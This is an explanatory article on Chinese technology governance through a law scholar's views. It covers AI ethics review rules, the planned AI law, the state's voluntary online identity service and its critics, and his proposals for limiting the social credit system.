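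Three kinds of project need a second review by government-appointed experts. CENA, a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, lists them as human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The experts have 30 days to respond, after which the committee must normally check on the project at least every six months. The measures also promise support for small companies and encourage certification and technical standards. These provisions are close to Shen's incentives and benchmarks.

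The X-ray developer must now justify its choice of training data to a committee. But the developer may appoint that committee itself, and Shen had good reasons to doubt the independence of ethics teams inside companies. The expert review is a stronger check for the projects it covers. It is too early to know how either check works in practice, because the industry ministry began a pilot programme only in May, in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

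A general AI law is further off. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei Xiaying (2025) argued that the time was not fully right for one, partly because the law can respond to technology only slowly and to a limited extent. The State Council, China's cabinet, nevertheless put comprehensive AI legislation on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

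In *中國人工智能立法*, Sun Xiaoxia (2026) wrote in June that drafting would go ahead and warned against building the law around a list of risks. Sun wants lawmakers to ask whether a system's judgement keeps up with its abilities and suits the task. A system that acts well but can't explain itself might be acceptable in a game but not in a courtroom. At the end of July the law was still unfinished, and the national planning agency promised to speed it up, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). For now, China is governing AI mainly through agency rules, including rules on human-like chat services that took effect in July, and through older laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

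## What has Shen said about the state's use of personal data?

On 26 July 2024 China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for a national online identity service. The service confirms users' identities for websites and apps, so that people don't have to give their details to each company. Shen thought this could protect people from companies, but he worried about what a single state system would do to the internet.

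### How the network number and certificate work

China already required online services to know who their users were. Hu Ling, a colleague of Shen's at Peking University Law School, said in a magazine interview that platforms had long relied mainly on phone numbers. People have to show identification to get a number, so the phone company knows who they are and the platform can rely on the number instead of checking their identity itself. According to China Media Project, some sites also asked users for their national ID number, and Huawei asked users of its cloud software for a face scan. Such data can leak, and a 2020 hack of Weibo, a social media site, exposed personal information about over 500 million people.

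Under the new system, a person downloads the police ministry's app and applies with an official identity document. The service checks the details against the national population database. It then issues a network number (网号), a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person without showing their name, and a network certificate (网证), which carries the number and other identity information in unreadable form. When the person signs up for a video site, for example, the site asks the service to verify them and normally receives only a pass or a fail. The site may not then demand readable details unless the user agrees or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

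| Who | Sign-up with a phone number | Sign-up with a network number |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Sees the phone number, and sometimes a name, ID number or face | Normally sees only whether the check succeeded |
| The phone company | Knows the subscriber's identity | Still knows it, because a phone line requires identification |
| The state's identity service | Plays no part | Can link the number to a real person |

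The service therefore hides the user from the company but not from the state. The police ministry says the service cannot track users, but von Carnap (2025), in *The New Geopolitics of Online Identities*, concludes that the state can always identify the person behind a check. Bloomberg's *China’s Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach* (2024) points out that the Chinese government could already see much of what people did online. The new service may give it a more direct and complete view.

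### Fewer collectors, one centre

Shen saw benefits in the plan. Biometric Update's *China releases draft case for national digital ID* reports that he told the South China Morning Post a unified identity could simplify online transactions. He also said that if fewer bodies collected identity details, people would be less likely to be asked for more than was necessary. The ministries' explanatory note on the draft gives nearly the same reason, saying that platforms had used the real-name requirement as an excuse to collect and keep too much personal information.

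Shen also claimed that having fewer data collectors lowers the chance of a leak, according to a Caixin report reproduced in BIIA's *China's digital ID proposal sparks debate about privacy and security*. This claim is less convincing, because even if there are fewer leaks, one from the central system could be much worse. The police also have a poor record on data security. In 2022 hackers stole a huge amount of personal data that the Shanghai police had left exposed online. Officials reply that the service checks people against information the government already holds. That is a reasonable point about names and ID numbers, but any log of which platforms a person had joined would be new information.

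Shen set out his doubts in an essay on the WeChat account of Peking University's Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law. According to Biometric Update, he wrote that centralized national surveillance programmes understandably make people nervous, and that fear of being watched could have a chilling effect on what they do online. Two human rights groups, CHRD and ARTICLE 19, later made a harsher version of this argument in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), warning that the rules would restrict free expression and hinder people who defend human rights.

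The essay also argued that a lively digital economy depends on "a multi-centred system rather than centralized monopolies". If every account depends on the same number, the government could in theory order all platforms to block a user, according to the South China Morning Post opinion column *China’s censorship of voices critical of proposed cyberspace ID*. At present, someone who breaks one platform's rules may lose that account and carry on elsewhere. Von Carnap sees a different economic cost, because platforms that receive only a pass or a fail have less data to sell, although China's leaders want a market in data.

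Protecting people from companies doesn't require a single state operator, though. The European Union is building a digital identity system in which it sets the standards, member states implement them, and outside providers can offer certified apps. This could provide much of the benefit Shen wanted with less of the centralization he feared, if the member states police it properly.

Finally, Shen questioned whether the service would stay voluntary. The draft let people choose whether to apply, but it also encouraged agencies and platforms to promote the service, which Shen told Caixin could make it mandatory in practice. He had described the same process in *社会信用体系建设的法治之道* (2019), an article on China's social credit system, which records and punishes untrustworthy conduct. He wrote that official encouragement easily becomes a requirement in China because the state owns many companies and many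 social organisations are attached to state bodies. A state-owned company, for example, may not feel free to decline a ministry's invitation.

### Other critics and the official defence

Zhao Hong, another professor at the law school, rejected even the benefit that Shen accepted. Zhao saw no good reason to assume that the state protects data better than companies do, and argued that people find it harder to refuse the state. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* translates Zhao's essay and sets it beside the official defence. Zhao argued that requiring a certificate to go online would amount to licensing internet access, the kind of approval Shen had studied ten years earlier. Zhao also feared that agencies with easy access to records of people's online activity would punish more of that activity.

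Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, made the more fundamental legal objection that no higher law provided a basis for the system, so the ministries might be exceeding their authority. She also thought its real purpose was to control what individuals said online.

The official defence appeared in an interview published by Xinhua. Yu Rui, of a research institute under the police ministry, said that nobody had to use the service, that the older methods of verification would remain, and that people could still browse without a network number. The interview also cited three statutes, including the Personal Information Protection Law, which directs the state to advance public services for confirming identity online. This provision is a good answer to Lao on whether the service may exist, but it would not justify making the service compulsory. Another of the three, the law against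 telecom and online fraud, provides for supporting voluntary use of the service, though it also lets companies recheck suspicious accounts through it.

The law firm Bird & Bird also thought the critics were too worried. According to Biometric Update's *China’s online ID system may not be so bad, says analysis*, the firm argued that a voluntary scheme was not designed to increase oversight of the internet. But this reassures only people who expect the scheme to stay voluntary, and Shen doubted that it would.

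Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told Bloomberg that the health codes, which the government used to record and control people's movements during the pandemic, may have made Chinese people warier. Shen is not known to have commented on the health codes. Daum thought the draft would give people more privacy from companies while the government kept its access, which is similar to the favourable half of Shen's view.

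Censors removed some of the criticism during the ministries' public comment period. Lao's Weibo post disappeared within days, and Zhao's original essay disappeared while The East is Read was editing its translation. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* describes wider deletion of critical comments. None of these accounts names Shen among the people censored.

### Has it stayed voluntary?

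Six government bodies issued the final rules in May 2025, which took effect on 15 July. Caixin's *China Stresses Soon-to-Launch National Digital ID Will Be Voluntary* (2025) reported that officials stressed the ID would be voluntary, and the final rules do protect choice better than the 2024 draft did.

The clearest change is in who is guaranteed equal service. Under the draft, platforms had to give people who used the network number the same service as everyone else. The final version instead protects people who don't use it, as long as they prove their identity in another way. It also adds penalties for platforms that break this clause, and requires agencies and key industries to keep other lawful ways of verifying people.

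The draft made the civil affairs, culture, broadcasting, health, railway and postal authorities responsible for promoting the service. The final rules drop that duty, along with the mention of railways and post. They still encourage agencies and key industries to promote it "on a voluntary basis", so the pressure Shen described is weaker but remains.

The draft defined the network number as corresponding "one-to-one" to a person's identity, but the final rules omit "one-to-one". This smaller change may matter for the fear of being blocked everywhere, because it might allow a person to have different numbers on different platforms, which would make it harder for companies to match accounts. The rules don't require this, however, and the state could link the numbers anyway.

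Few people had signed up by late 2025. The police ministry had quietly put a trial version of the app in Apple's store in June 2023, and within a week of the 2024 draft more than 50 popular apps had tested the system. Around the time of the final rules, the app had 16 million downloads and 6 million applications for credentials, according to government figures cited by China Media Project. In October 2025 von Carnap still put the number of active users at about 6 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the population. He compared the service to China's state digital currency, which has struggled against Alipay and WeChat Pay because it offers people little they don't already have.

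By then, neither Shen's prediction nor his hopes had come true. Platforms still held the details of nearly everyone else, and the service can substantially reduce the number of collectors only if a large share of the public uses it. But wide use would also make it harder to refuse, because companies would have little reason to maintain a second method for the few people who don't use the service, so that is when the rule on equal service would matter most.

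There are some signs of pressure in that direction. Von Carnap reports that some officials want to make the number compulsory. When state television broadcast instructions for applying, it mentioned only once, in passing, that this was voluntary. It also quoted a Tsinghua professor who expected people to use the number wherever they now show an identity card, which could include railway stations.

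However, rules announced in November 2025 would have AI companies register users by phone number or national ID, according to *Internet real-name system in China*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki. If that is accurate, these older methods were still acceptable for a new kind of service four months after the identity rules took effect.

The draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of January 2026 would penalise people who try to get round real-name registration, according to the same page. The draft puts the police ministry in charge of preventing online crime, and applies to foreign companies serving users in mainland China if they break its rules and harm Chinese interests. The penalties would make it riskier to stay anonymous, but they would not in themselves make the network number compulsory, because people could still register in other ways and so choose which body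 identified them.

### The limits Shen wanted

The power to shut someone out of every platform would resemble what a slogan of the social credit system describes, "one breach, restrictions everywhere" (一处失信，处处受限). In his 2019 article, Shen called on the government to abandon that slogan and made his most detailed proposals for limiting what the state does with records about people.

The social credit system expanded rapidly after a 2014 State Council plan. Its stated aim was honesty, but Shen argued that it was also meant to enforce laws that people were ignoring. One agency records a breach, and other agencies and companies then impose restrictions. Shen accepted that this had some effect. By February 2019, courts had blocked people who defied their judgments from taking flights 19.41 million times, and 3.66 million of those people had later complied.

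Shen worried that a record kept by strangers captures one fact about a person and then affects how they are treated elsewhere. He gave the example of Kong Yiji, a poor scholar in a Lu Xun story who sometimes steals but always pays his tavern bill. The tavern keeper knows this and lets him drink on credit. If Kong's thefts had put him on a blacklist, he would probably have lost that credit.

Shen's main real-world example was young men who refused to serve after joining the army. The Military Service Law already allowed fines, a ban on government jobs, and a two-year ban on going abroad or entering a school. Local governments added their own penalties, such as denying the men permission to run a business for three years or putting a permanent note in the household register. One district in Guizhou also excluded their families from hardship aid and subsidised housing. Shen objected that these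 penalties had no proper connection with military service, went further than necessary, and varied from place to place.

He wanted the system to deal only with serious matters, such as food safety and commercial fraud. He also set out what kind of legal document could create each penalty. An agency could keep records, issue reminders or inspect someone more often under its own documents, because none of these takes away a right. Publishing a person's name would need at least a formal government rule. Only a statute could bar someone from the civil service, and limits on travel would need a statute or a document that a statute authorised.

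By the same reasoning, a ministry rule would not be enough to cut people off from the internet for refusing a network number. But Shen didn't think a statute would be enough on its own either. In 2018 the legislature barred people "lawfully listed" for joint punishment from the civil service, before any statute had defined who could be listed. He warned that such laws could make the system look lawful without making it fair, so they would also have to respect privacy and proportionality.

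Shen recommended the OECD's 1980 privacy principles, under which an organisation should collect only the data it needs and use it only for the stated purpose. He thought public bodies had most of the same duties, but he made a large exception for credit records. Because these are in effect records of offences, he thought agencies would not need to notify people or get their consent first. The final rules on online identity are stricter. They generally require notice and consent, and they forbid the service from using the data for anything except registering and verifying identity. But they allow exceptions under other laws and administrative regulations, and a later law could widen these exceptions.

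Shen also wanted people to be able to challenge both a penalty and the rule behind it, which he thought might be the hardest of his proposals to achieve. He found the existing channels for reviewing rules not open, fair or authoritative enough. The identity service has a similar weakness, because the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration are in charge of it and also decide whether to punish a platform that turns away people without a network number.
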